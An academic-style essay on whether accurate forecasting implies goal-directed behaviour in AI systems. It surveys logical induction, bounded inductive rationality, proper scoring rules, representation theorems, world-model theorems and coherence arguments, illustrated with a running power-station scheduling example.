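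The theorem requires strategies to respond continuously to prices, because otherwise there may be no price at which a trader neither buys nor sells. For example, if a self-referential statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. If the trader's orders have to change continuously, they must be zero at some price in between. The algorithm finds a close approximation to this fixed point by brute-force search. The approximation lets the trader gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to less than one dollar over all time.

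A second part of the algorithm gives each trader a budget. If a trader has four dollars left in some world that is still possible, and today's orders could lose eight dollars in that world, the algorithm halves the orders. A trader that has lost its whole budget in any such world can no longer trade.

The last part, the *trading firm*, combines the budgeted traders into a single trader and includes more of them each day. If the firm cannot exploit a market, no efficiently computable trader can.

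Accurate traders come to dominate without the algorithm having to judge which trader reasons better. Suppose that at price p, one trader buys 0.8 − p shares in a statement and another buys 3(0.4 − p). Their orders cancel at 50 cents, when the first buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. If the statement is true, each share pays $1, so the first trader gains 15 cents and the second loses 15 cents. After enough losses like this, the second trader's budget limits its orders, and prices move towards the first trader's estimates.

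### What the criterion guarantees

Most of the theorems have proofs of the same form: if the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit the market. For example, if the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Every price therefore converges to a limit:

$$P_\infty(\varphi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\varphi)$$

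The limiting prices are also probabilistically coherent. They equal 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every disprovable one, and they satisfy the laws of probability for statements that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

Pricing every theorem at 1 in the limit is easy, since a program could price everything at 0 and raise each price to 1 when the proof arrives. The more impressive results concern statements whose proofs are still far off. Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, and so on. Then

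$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to 1$$

however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. The price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches one dollar by day n, even if running the program on that input would take vastly longer. The prices of the three separate outputs also come to add up to one dollar, long before anybody can tell which output is correct.

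Where there is no pattern to find, prices approach the fraction of claims that are true. The paper's example uses digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the positions are soon beyond any practical calculation. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays near it until the reasoner has the resources to work out the digit.

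The prices are also calibrated. If the market prices statements near 80 cents infinitely often, and the proportion of these that are true settles down, it settles near 80%. A stronger theorem covers any efficient rule for picking out particular days, including rules that depend on the prices. Let wᵢ be the weight that the rule gives to day i, and let θᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The average error on the chosen days is

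$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,(P_i(\varphi_i) - \theta_i)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}$$

If this average converges, it converges to 0, but it may not converge. For example, the statements might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and more, where a single unpredictable digit makes the statements in each block all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is right for every statement, but during a block of a billion true ones the average error moves far from 0. The average error does converge to 0 if the reasoner can find out how earlier statements turned out before it has to price the next.

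Logical inductors also have accurate credences about their own credences. If an efficient program writes out statements such as "the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7", the market comes to price them near one dollar when they are true and near zero when they are false, except when the price of φₙ is very close to 0.6 or 0.7. For a statement that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8, the price approaches 0.8 and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 it will fall on.

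Today's price also approaches the market's expectation of its own later price. For a reasoner that learns by thinking, this is the counterpart of the rule against planning to change a credence without new evidence.

### Whether this is efficiency without goals

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what computer programs will output. In the limit, it comes close to epistemic efficiency relative to every observer that uses a computationally efficient method. An observer who could keep predicting the direction of its errors at limited risk could make unlimited profits by trading on them, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

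Nothing in the algorithm looks like a preference about the world. The market sets prices and does not select among options. A trader is a formula for turning prices into orders, and the formula stays the same whether it makes or loses money. The price search does have a target, which is to keep the trading firm from profiting in any world. Because the target covers every world, information about which world the prices might bring about would not help the search.

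A sharper test uses Michael Caie's statement, which is true exactly when the believer's credence in it is below 0.5. A believer who cared only about accuracy would assign 0.5 to the statement and 1 to its negation. A logical inductor cannot keep doing this on a sequence of such statements, because a trader could sell one share in the statement and one in its negation for a total of $1.50, then owe only $1 whichever was true. The inductor's prices instead approach 0.5 for both, which doubles the Brier penalty. It therefore passes up a gain in accuracy that an agent whose goal was accuracy would take.

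This is good evidence that efficiency and instrumental coherence are logically separable, and it is more than a thought experiment because the algorithm is computable. It is much weaker evidence about systems anybody could build. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it uses resources wastefully and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to appear. They also prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion. A logical inductor could therefore price statements absurdly for its first billion days, and nobody could tell from a finite record whether a system is a logical inductor.

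Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still argue that good prediction requires planning, because the algorithm relies on unlimited time and doesn't choose which computations are worth running.

Guarantees at finite times would make the theory more useful to a forecaster, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, lists their absence as a gap. The theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and it sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. For the power-station schedules, the theory at most suggests what good reasoning would look like. If the system has seen the answers to many similar problems, its credence that a cheap schedule exists should roughly match how often one existed before, unless it can find a better method in the time available. The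 forecaster will have to measure how many problems the system needs to see first.

### Actions that the reasoner almost never takes

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent that maximizes expected utility using a logical inductor's credences can choose badly even in a trivial problem. The agent can take either five dollars, with utility 0.5, or ten dollars, with utility 1. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its utility given each action and takes the action with the higher estimate.

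With at least one logical inductor, this agent settles on taking five dollars. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and bets that the agent's utility would be about 0 if it took ten. The bet is void if the agent does not take ten. The bet keeps the inductor's estimate of that utility low, so the agent takes five. The trader then gets its money back and makes the same bet the next day.

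When an action is improbable, a small change in one credence can reverse a decision that depends on what would follow from that action. Suppose the credence that the agent will take ten is 0.001. The credence that it will take ten and be glad of it can then be anything from 0 to 0.001. The conditional credence that it will be glad if it takes ten is the second number divided by the first, so a change of at most 0.001 in the second number can move the conditional credence anywhere from 0 to 1.

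This agent's forecasts may be very accurate. It expects to take five dollars and receive a utility of 0.5, and it does. Its only mistake is about what would have happened if it had taken ten dollars, and no scoring rule penalizes that mistake because the agent never takes ten.

The example is a worst case, because it relies on a hostile trader that starts out rich. Garrabrant shows that the criterion permits the failure, but he doesn't show that most logical inductors would suffer from it. A commenter on his post pointed out that the problem goes away if the inductor respects elementary logic every day and gives a credence of 1 to whatever it has already proved, since the agent can prove what each action yields. But this fix doesn't work for decisions whose consequences the agent can only estimate from experience, which include most decisions about power stations.

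A common remedy is to make the agent explore by occasionally taking each action, regardless of what it expects to happen. The agent then gathers evidence about taking the ten dollars and does so nearly every time. Garrabrant objects that random actions can be disastrous, and an electricity company would be unlikely to let a system shut down power stations at random.

He also objects that an action taken at random can have different effects from the same action taken deliberately. Suppose the agent's utility is

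$$U = \frac{A + 100\,P(A = 5)}{1000}$$

where A is the amount it takes and P(A = 5) is the inductor's credence, just beforehand, that it will take five. An agent that reliably took five would get about 0.105, and one that reliably took ten would get about 0.010. But the inductor cannot foresee when the agent will explore, so on those occasions the credence stays the same and taking ten always looks slightly better. The agent learns to take ten and ends up with about a tenth of the utility it could have had.

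### Separate machinery for decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices and rewards instead of credences. In each of a series of decision problems, an agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no rewards to the options the agent didn't pick, which avoids the question of what rewards they would have given.

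The agent is compared with a set of *hypotheses*, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions:

- its estimates are not too high on average, in the limit;
- if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have reason to distrust it. It must have followed the recommendation in enough rounds for the total shortfall of rewards below promises to grow without limit.

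Suppose the agent can take either a sure reward x, which varies from round to round, or a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of π is 1. Following the hypothesis "take x and expect x" always yields the promised reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, following the hypothesis "take the bet and expect slightly less than one half" yields at least the promised reward on average, so the estimates must also be at least one half in the limit. Since the estimates cannot be too high on average, the agent must earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the bet when x is below one half and the sure reward when x is above it, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

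The same reasoning solves the problem of the five and ten dollars. The hypothesis "take ten and expect 1" predicts a higher reward than the 0.5 the agent settles for. The agent can keep rejecting this hypothesis only if it has tested it and seen it fail. But testing it means taking the ten dollars, and the agent then receives the predicted 1. A conditional bet can remain untested forever, but the second condition does not let the agent keep ignoring a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward.

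Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises but cannot bid more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the winner receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another chance. In one version, the allowance of hypothesis i in round n is 1/(ni²), which gives the first hypothesis about 14.4 over a million rounds. If it must bid more than 0.5 to win and never receives any reward, it can win at most 28 of those rounds.

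Trying a bad option 28 times in a million rounds does little harm when the worst possible reward is 0. It could do great harm if one of those trials blacked out a city, and the theory does not cover a loss that ends the series of rounds. The agent also aims only at the reward in the current round, so it need not have stable preferences about the future. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, like those of a logical inductor. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture.

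The two theories therefore cover different abilities. An agent can satisfy the logical induction criterion and forecast what happens accurately while still choosing badly again and again. Bounded inductive rationality rules out such choices, but it requires rewards and a policy of testing, and a logical inductor has neither. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with some randomization could be used as components of their agents. They leave open whether their criterion could be strengthened to also guarantee coherent credences.

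## Whether accurate forecasts imply preferences

A logical inductor has accurate credences but no goals. This is possible because a proper score, which measures accuracy, averages the losses that many different users would suffer by relying on the forecasts. A system with a good score is therefore useful to all of them, whatever they want.

### Accuracy as an average over users

Suppose the electricity company has to decide each evening whether to start a reserve station. Starting it costs $20,000. If the company leaves it off and record demand arrives, emergency power costs $100,000. If p is the credence in record demand, leaving the station off has an expected cost of $100,000p, so starting it has the lower expected cost when p is above 0.2.

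Dividing both costs by their sum gives 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, shows that any choice between acting and not acting on a yes-or-no event can be rescaled this way, so that a false alarm costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and the user acts when the forecast is above the threshold c. In his example, a walker who hates getting wet more than carrying an umbrella has a threshold of 0.4.

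Now imagine many users who all rely on the same forecast p, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold of p or more has failed to act and loses 1 − c. If it doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below p has acted and loses c. The average losses in the two cases are

$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

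Doubling these gives the Brier penalties, (1 − p)² and p². For example, a forecast of 0.3 gives these users an average loss of 0.245 if the event happens and 0.045 if it doesn't, and its Brier penalties are 0.49 and 0.09.

Some thresholds may matter more than others, because more users have them or because more money is at stake. Let m(c) be the weight on threshold c. The penalties are then

$$g_1(p) = \int_p^1 (1-c)\,m(c)\,dc \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_0(p) = \int_0^p c\,m(c)\,dc$$

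where g₁ applies if the event happens and g₀ if it doesn't. By a theorem from Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, every such weighting produces a proper score, and the score is strictly proper if no range of thresholds has zero weight. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper score comes from a weighting of this kind. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof under some simplifying assumptions.

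The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) produces the logarithmic score, which therefore gives most weight to thresholds near 0 or 1. Levinstein's example is house insurance, since a homeowner who puts the chance of a fire at 0.01 will pay far more for a policy than one who puts it at 0.0001. The logarithmic score fits even this case imperfectly, because nobody acts differently on credences of one in a million and one in ten million. For decisions about picnics and umbrellas, he prefers the spherical score, which gives most weight to thresholds near 0.5.

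The weights also explain why the Brier and logarithmic scores ranked systems A and B differently on ten events that all happened. A gave nine of the events a probability of 1 and the tenth 0.001, while B gave each 0.6. Users with thresholds from 0.001 up to 0.6 do better with B, because they act every time, whereas with A they miss the tenth event. Users with thresholds of 0.6 or more do better with A, because with B they miss all ten. A does better under the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally. B does better under the logarithmic score, which gives much more weight to users with very low thresholds. A system that is at least as good as another for users at every threshold is at least as good under every proper score.

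A forecast can be far from accurate and still serve a single user. The electricity company starts its station at any forecast above 0.2, so forecasts of 0.25 and 0.99 are equally useful to it. A system trained only to make this decision well could report wildly exaggerated credences without making worse decisions, provided they fell on the correct side of 0.2. A strictly proper score would penalize the exaggeration because it takes every decision threshold into account.

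Levinstein's derivation starts from the preferences of the forecast's user rather than the forecaster. He assumes that the user maximizes expected utility and that neither the forecast nor the user's action affects the event. Leonard Savage, who studied proper scores in 1971, treated a report as a choice from a menu of bets, where reporting p means accepting the penalties that go with p. This gets honest answers from someone who wants to avoid penalties. Schervish used scores to compare forecasters by their past performance, which works whether or not the forecasters want anything.

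A functionalist might object that a state counts as a belief only if it combines with desires to produce action, so a system without preferences has no credences. Levinstein mentions this view as a reason for grounding the value of accuracy in its practical use. If this view is right, the system's outputs are forecasts rather than credences. The objection doesn't affect epistemic efficiency, because an observer can check whether the system's errors are predictable without deciding what a belief is.

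### From choices to credences

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that Joyce's argument from accuracy doesn't connect a believer's probabilities to its actions. He finds a similar gap in representation theorems, which derive probabilities from preferences but don't show that those probabilities are the believer's actual credences.

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey worked out the basic method for inferring credences and utilities from preferences. The method assigns utilities of 1 and 0 to a good outcome and a bad one, then uses an event, such as a coin toss, that the system doesn't care about in itself. If the system is indifferent between getting the good outcome on heads and getting it on tails, with the bad outcome otherwise, its credence in heads must be 0.5. Any outcome it finds exactly as attractive as this gamble must have a utility of 0.5,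 and repeating the step locates outcomes with utilities of 0.25, 0.75 and so on. These utilities can then be used to find other credences. If the system is indifferent between a sure outcome with a utility of 0.25 and a gamble that yields the good outcome if demand breaks the record and the bad one otherwise, its credence in record demand must be 0.25.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 Savage proved a more general theorem that derives both the credences and the utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, summarize the usual form of such results. If a chooser's preferences satisfy certain constraints, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then exactly one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of scale) give expected utilities that rank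 the options as the chooser does.

The constraints govern only how preferences relate to one another, so the probabilities derived from those preferences may be very inaccurate. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* criticizes decision theorists for seldom separating the problem of measuring degrees of belief from that of justifying claims about rational belief. Ramsey's procedure could measure a system's credences perfectly without giving anyone a reason to trust them.

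Inferring a system's credences from its preferences requires an assumption about its utilities. Suppose an AI system is indifferent between receiving a dollar if tomorrow is cold and receiving a dollar if it isn't. It may think the two equally likely and value the dollar equally either way. But it may also have a credence of only 1/3 in cold and value a dollar twice as much on cold days, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems use utilities that don't vary with the state of the world, so they would assign the system a credence of 0.5 in both cases.

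A deeper objection is that a representation may not describe anything inside the system. Meacham and Weisberg say that a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, but this doesn't make it one. In another example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected-utility maximizer until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences among actions unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his mind. A more realistic case is someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless but still leaves the room to avoid touching one.

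Lyle Zynda raised a related problem in 2000. Choices that fit expected-utility maximization also fit rules applied to numbers that don't obey the laws of probability. For example, a system could use b = 9p + 1 in place of each credence p, so that the numbers run from 1 to 10. If it weights each utility by b − 1 and adds up the results, it will make the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer, even though its numbers for rain and no rain sum to 11. This may be only a change of units, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses when two representations describe different psychologies and when they differ only in notation.

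The objection matters in practice because a forecaster sees only a few of a system's choices and wants to predict others, and the probabilities that fit the choices she has seen may not predict the next one. If she knew all of the system's preferences, the objection would matter little, because any correct representation would predict its choices. She may also want to predict what forecast the system will report when asked. It may report a 0.05 probability of record demand even if it starts the reserve station as though its credence were above 0.2.

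### Four combinations

The accuracy of a system's forecasts and the coherence of its choices can vary independently. For example, four systems might each forecast demand and then decide whether to start the reserve station.

| | Coherent choices | Incoherent choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate forecasts** | Starts the station whenever its forecast is above 0.2 | Uses a threshold of 0.05 when the request mentions blackouts and 0.5 when it mentions costs |
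| **Absurd forecasts** | Always uses a threshold of 0.2, but is certain that every full moon brings record demand | Has the same belief about the moon, and its threshold changes with the wording |

The two accurate systems can make exactly the same forecasts. But at a forecast of 0.3, the one with a shifting threshold starts the station after one request and leaves it off after another, even though the possible outcomes and their costs are the same. No single set of preferences over those outcomes fits both choices. The systems differ only in the rule that turns forecasts into actions, and a programmer could fix that rule with one line of code. Accuracy therefore does not imply coherence, but an accurate predictor may need only a small addition to become part of a coherent chooser.

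The system with a fixed threshold and a strange belief about the moon is a coherent maximizer. It can conditionalize perfectly and still never correct that belief. Suppose it was always certain that demand is high at a full moon but allowed that the demand meter might fail. When the meter shows ordinary demand at a full moon, the system concludes that the meter has failed. It will keep starting the station at every full moon, at $20,000 a time, and Savage's theorem does not rule this out.

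### What competence requires

Coherence does not guarantee good forecasts, but success at a wide range of tasks comes much closer to doing so. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which can achieve enough different goals must contain an approximate model of how its environment works. The theorem makes no assumption that the agent has rational preferences. It assumes only competence, in a simplified setting:

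- The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. Every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent sees the full state and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or in the next step, and either-or combinations of such sequences.
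- For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Let P be the true probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. An observer who can see how the agent would act for each goal can compute an estimate P̂ whose error has the limit

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose an old power station starts successfully on 70% of attempts. The agent must press one of two buttons and then try to start the station 100 times. Button A commits it to the goal of at most k successes, and button B to the goal of more than k. For low values of k, a perfect agent presses B. At k = 70 it switches to A, because 70 or fewer successes are more likely than 71 or more. An observer can divide this switching point by 100 to estimate the success rate as 0.7.

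This goal has 201 subgoals, one for the button and two for each attempt. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. The estimate is within about 0.05 of the true 0.7 if the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, and within about 0.065 if it succeeds only half as often. With 10,000 attempts instead of 100, the 90% agent's estimate would be within 0.005.

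Rare events are a serious exception for anyone running a power grid. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error for the 90% agent with 100 attempts is about 0.003, more than three times that probability. Such an agent could be competent at every goal in the theorem's range and still treat the accident as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on its assumptions holding perfectly, although the environment was tiny.

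Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that don't see the full state and to agents that sometimes act at random. For random agents, δ must be below one half. The two-button example shows why, since an agent that picked a button by tossing a coin could succeed half as often as the best possible agent without knowing anything about the station.

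The theorem requires goals with several steps. An agent that only has to care about the immediate result of its next action can act perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive useful bounds on the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour. Similarly, the company with a single threshold only needs to know whether the forecast should be above or below 0.2.

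The theorem doesn't imply its converse, that a system with an accurate model of its environment must be a competent agent, or at least have goals. The theorem recovers the model from the agent's behaviour and the goals it was given, whereas planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal. A table of transition probabilities describes what would happen after each action but doesn't favour any action, and two planners with opposite goals could use the same table. Even the agents in the theorem need no stable goals of their own, since they pursue whichever goal they receive.

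Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also describe a variant in which the agent is competent by the standard of its own model instead of the true probabilities. The same method then recovers the agent's beliefs. If the fixed-threshold system that believes full moons bring record demand were made more versatile, the method would recover that belief.

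An accurate model still makes it easier to build an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that someone with such a model can work out a good strategy for any well-defined objective, with no further experience of the environment. Besides the model, the agent needs an objective and a way to search for actions that serve it.

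## When to expect expected-utility maximization

A model of the environment becomes part of an agent only when something supplies an objective. According to an influential argument in AI safety, any sufficiently capable system will behave as if it had an objective, because otherwise it would keep throwing away things it values. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky later developed it. If it worked without further assumptions, a highly capable predictor would also have to be an expected-utility maximizer.

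### The von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms

The argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences among *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A system *weakly* prefers L to M if it likes L at least as much as M. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the system weakly prefers at least one to the other.
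- *Transitivity*: if it weakly prefers L to M and M to N, it weakly prefers L to N.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse. For example, a system that prefers cheap power to expensive power, and expensive power to a blackout, must accept some small enough risk of a blackout to get cheap power.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for every other probability above zero.

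If a system's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that it weakly prefers L to M exactly when

$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to outcome ω. The converse also holds, so a system that violates any axiom is not an expected-utility maximizer in this sense. Some researchers use a weaker standard. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which measures the preferences of language models, calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive.

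### Money pumps and wasteful trades

The theorem gives no reason to expect a real system to satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide one by describing trades that a system violating an axiom would accept, even though the trades are certain to leave it worse off.

In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He starts with a slice of mushroom and pays a cent to swap it for pineapple. He then swaps for free to onion and again to mushroom, which leaves him where he started but one cent poorer. In Omohundro's version, a traveller with circular preferences among three cities wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

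A diner who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid the money pump. He would see that accepting the onion slice leads back to mushroom, so he would pay his cent and keep the pineapple. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires the argument to work even against someone who knows what choices are coming.

Yudkowsky illustrates independence with a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let winning nothing have utility 0, winning $1 million utility 1, and winning $5 million utility v. The first preference requires 0.9v to be less than 1, but the second requires 0.45v to be more than 0.5, and so 0.9v to be more than 1.

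Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone with these preferences gets to play, and a switch is set to the $1 million prize. Before the toss, she pays a cent to move the switch to the gamble on $5 million. If she gets to play, she now prefers the certain million and pays another cent to move the switch back. However the coin lands, she would have done better to leave the switch alone.

Inconsistent choices can be wasteful even when nobody is trying to exploit them. The system described earlier forecasts demand accurately, but it starts the reserve station when the forecast chance of a shortage is above 0.05 if the request mentions blackouts, and only above 0.5 if it mentions costs. One night, the forecast is 0.1 and the request mentions blackouts, so the system starts the station. The next night, the forecast is 0.3 and the request mentions costs, so it leaves the station off. Over the two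 nights, it spends $20,000 and leaves a 0.3 chance of a shortage. The opposite choices would have cost the same and left only a 0.1 chance, which is better for anyone who wants fewer shortages, whatever dollar value they put on avoiding one.

Yudkowsky claims that if no consistent exchange rate fits a system's trades, the system could rearrange them to get more of one thing it values without getting less of another. The system need not represent this rate explicitly. If a hospital administrator accepts every option costing less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option costing more than $600,000, those choices are consistent with any price in between.

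To reach a conclusion about AI, the argument needs three premises: the system values something, it faces repeated trade-offs in what it values, and something corrects it when it loses. Yudkowsky states the first premise when he says that a wasteful fruit trader does badly only if she places some value on apples. Omohundro's 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, also starts from goals, defining an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world.

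### The triviality objection

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that the conclusion is empty unless something restricts the utility function. For any system whatever, let h be the history so far and a the next action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

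If U assigns utility 1 to whatever action a system takes and less to every other action, the system always maximizes U. This is true even of a robot that only twitches, and it is also true of a pure predictor if U assigns 1 to whatever forecast it gives.

Even the victim of a money pump passes the test. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. If he most wanted a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, he got what he wanted every time.

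The claim has more content if the utility function is reasonably simple and depends only on the state of the world at a given time. Value assigned to "a carrot at the second trade" would then not count. The function must also favour some states over others, because a system that valued all states equally would maximize its utility whatever it did. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system will have a utility function over states, and points out that such functions leave out some things people care about. For example, an electricity company may want to warn customers before it cuts their power, but a description of the grid afterwards doesn't show whether it did.

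One could reply that Yudkowsky already restricts the utilities by assuming that the system wants ordinary goods, such as money or fruit, so he is making a substantive claim about how it will trade them. But an argument that assumes these wants can't also derive them from the system's capability.

Katja Grace replies differently in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). She accepts that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but thinks that a system that becomes more coherent will probably keep preferences close to those it started with. A system that used to accept anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to perform one exact sequence of trades. It would then pursue much the same things with less waste, so it would look more goal-directed. This seems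 plausible for a system that already has rough preferences, but it gives us no reason to expect a robot that only twitches to change.

Bales thinks the argument can become informative if researchers find independent evidence about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have, for example by studying current training methods. They would also have to restrict the credences they attribute to a system, because strange enough beliefs can explain almost any choice. Epistemic efficiency helps here because, if a system's forecasts are accurate and it acts on them, researchers can treat its beliefs as known and infer its values from its choices.

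### Options that a system cannot compare

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes that a system must satisfy the axioms to avoid losses. He argues that no theorem shows that a system must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and Dutch book arguments restrict credences rather than preferences. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay objects that critics wrongly treat von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the main coherence theorem. Yudkowsky points instead to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does connect expected utility with avoiding inferior strategies. But Thornley notes that Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

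Completeness excludes what Thornley calls *preferential gaps*. Suppose a system that schedules power stations can choose among three plans:

- Plan A burns gas and costs $500,000.
- Plan A-minus is identical to plan A but costs $501,000.
- Plan B drains part of a lake.

The system prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. If it were merely indifferent between A and B, the $1,000 difference between A and A-minus would make it prefer B to A-minus. No utility function fits these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A-minus, but A must have more utility than A-minus. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) makes the same point with pizza toppings.

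Such a system can lose $1,000 by swapping A for B and then B for A-minus. Its preferences permit both trades but don't require either. Thornley proposes that the system never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has given up A, it refuses A-minus and keeps B, which it doesn't consider worse than A.

He also shows that the rule never makes the system act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between C and D. If both were worse than A, it would have foreseen this choice and avoided it, so at least one of them is not worse than A. The rule could make the system act against a preference only by excluding C as worse than A and leaving D, when the system prefers C to D. But then D would also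 be worse than A by transitivity, which is impossible because C and D cannot both be worse than A.

The rule has drawbacks. The system must remember what it has refused, and an observer must also know this history to predict whether it will choose B or A-minus. A system that started with B may accept A-minus, while one that gave up A for B will not. The system also needs foresight to avoid situations where the rule forbids every option. If the lake unexpectedly freezes and leaves only A-minus and an even more expensive gas plan, the rule forbids both. An electricity company regularly faces such surprises.

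In the comments on Thornley's essay, Shah agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition but thought the definition odd, since every theorem has assumptions. He offered a small theorem showing that if nobody can pump a system for money, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley replied that having no cycles is a weaker condition than transitivity, which expected utility requires. For example, the preferences among the three power plans contain no cycle, but no utility function fits them.

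A more serious challenge concerns the assumption that strict preferences are transitive. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that plausible decision theories for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if they obey the *Never Worse Principle*, which forbids preferring one option to another that never does worse. Agents that violate transitivity would face a money pump that is, according to the paper, more serious than the one used to argue for completeness.

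Another worry is that the rule gradually fills the gaps until the system behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) studies a related rule, which builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), and proves that it avoids sure losses even when chance events intervene. Petersen also proves limits on how far the gaps can fill for systems that don't know what choices lie ahead. If no new options appear, the gaps do not fill at all, and some sets of options remain incomparable however many choices the system faces.

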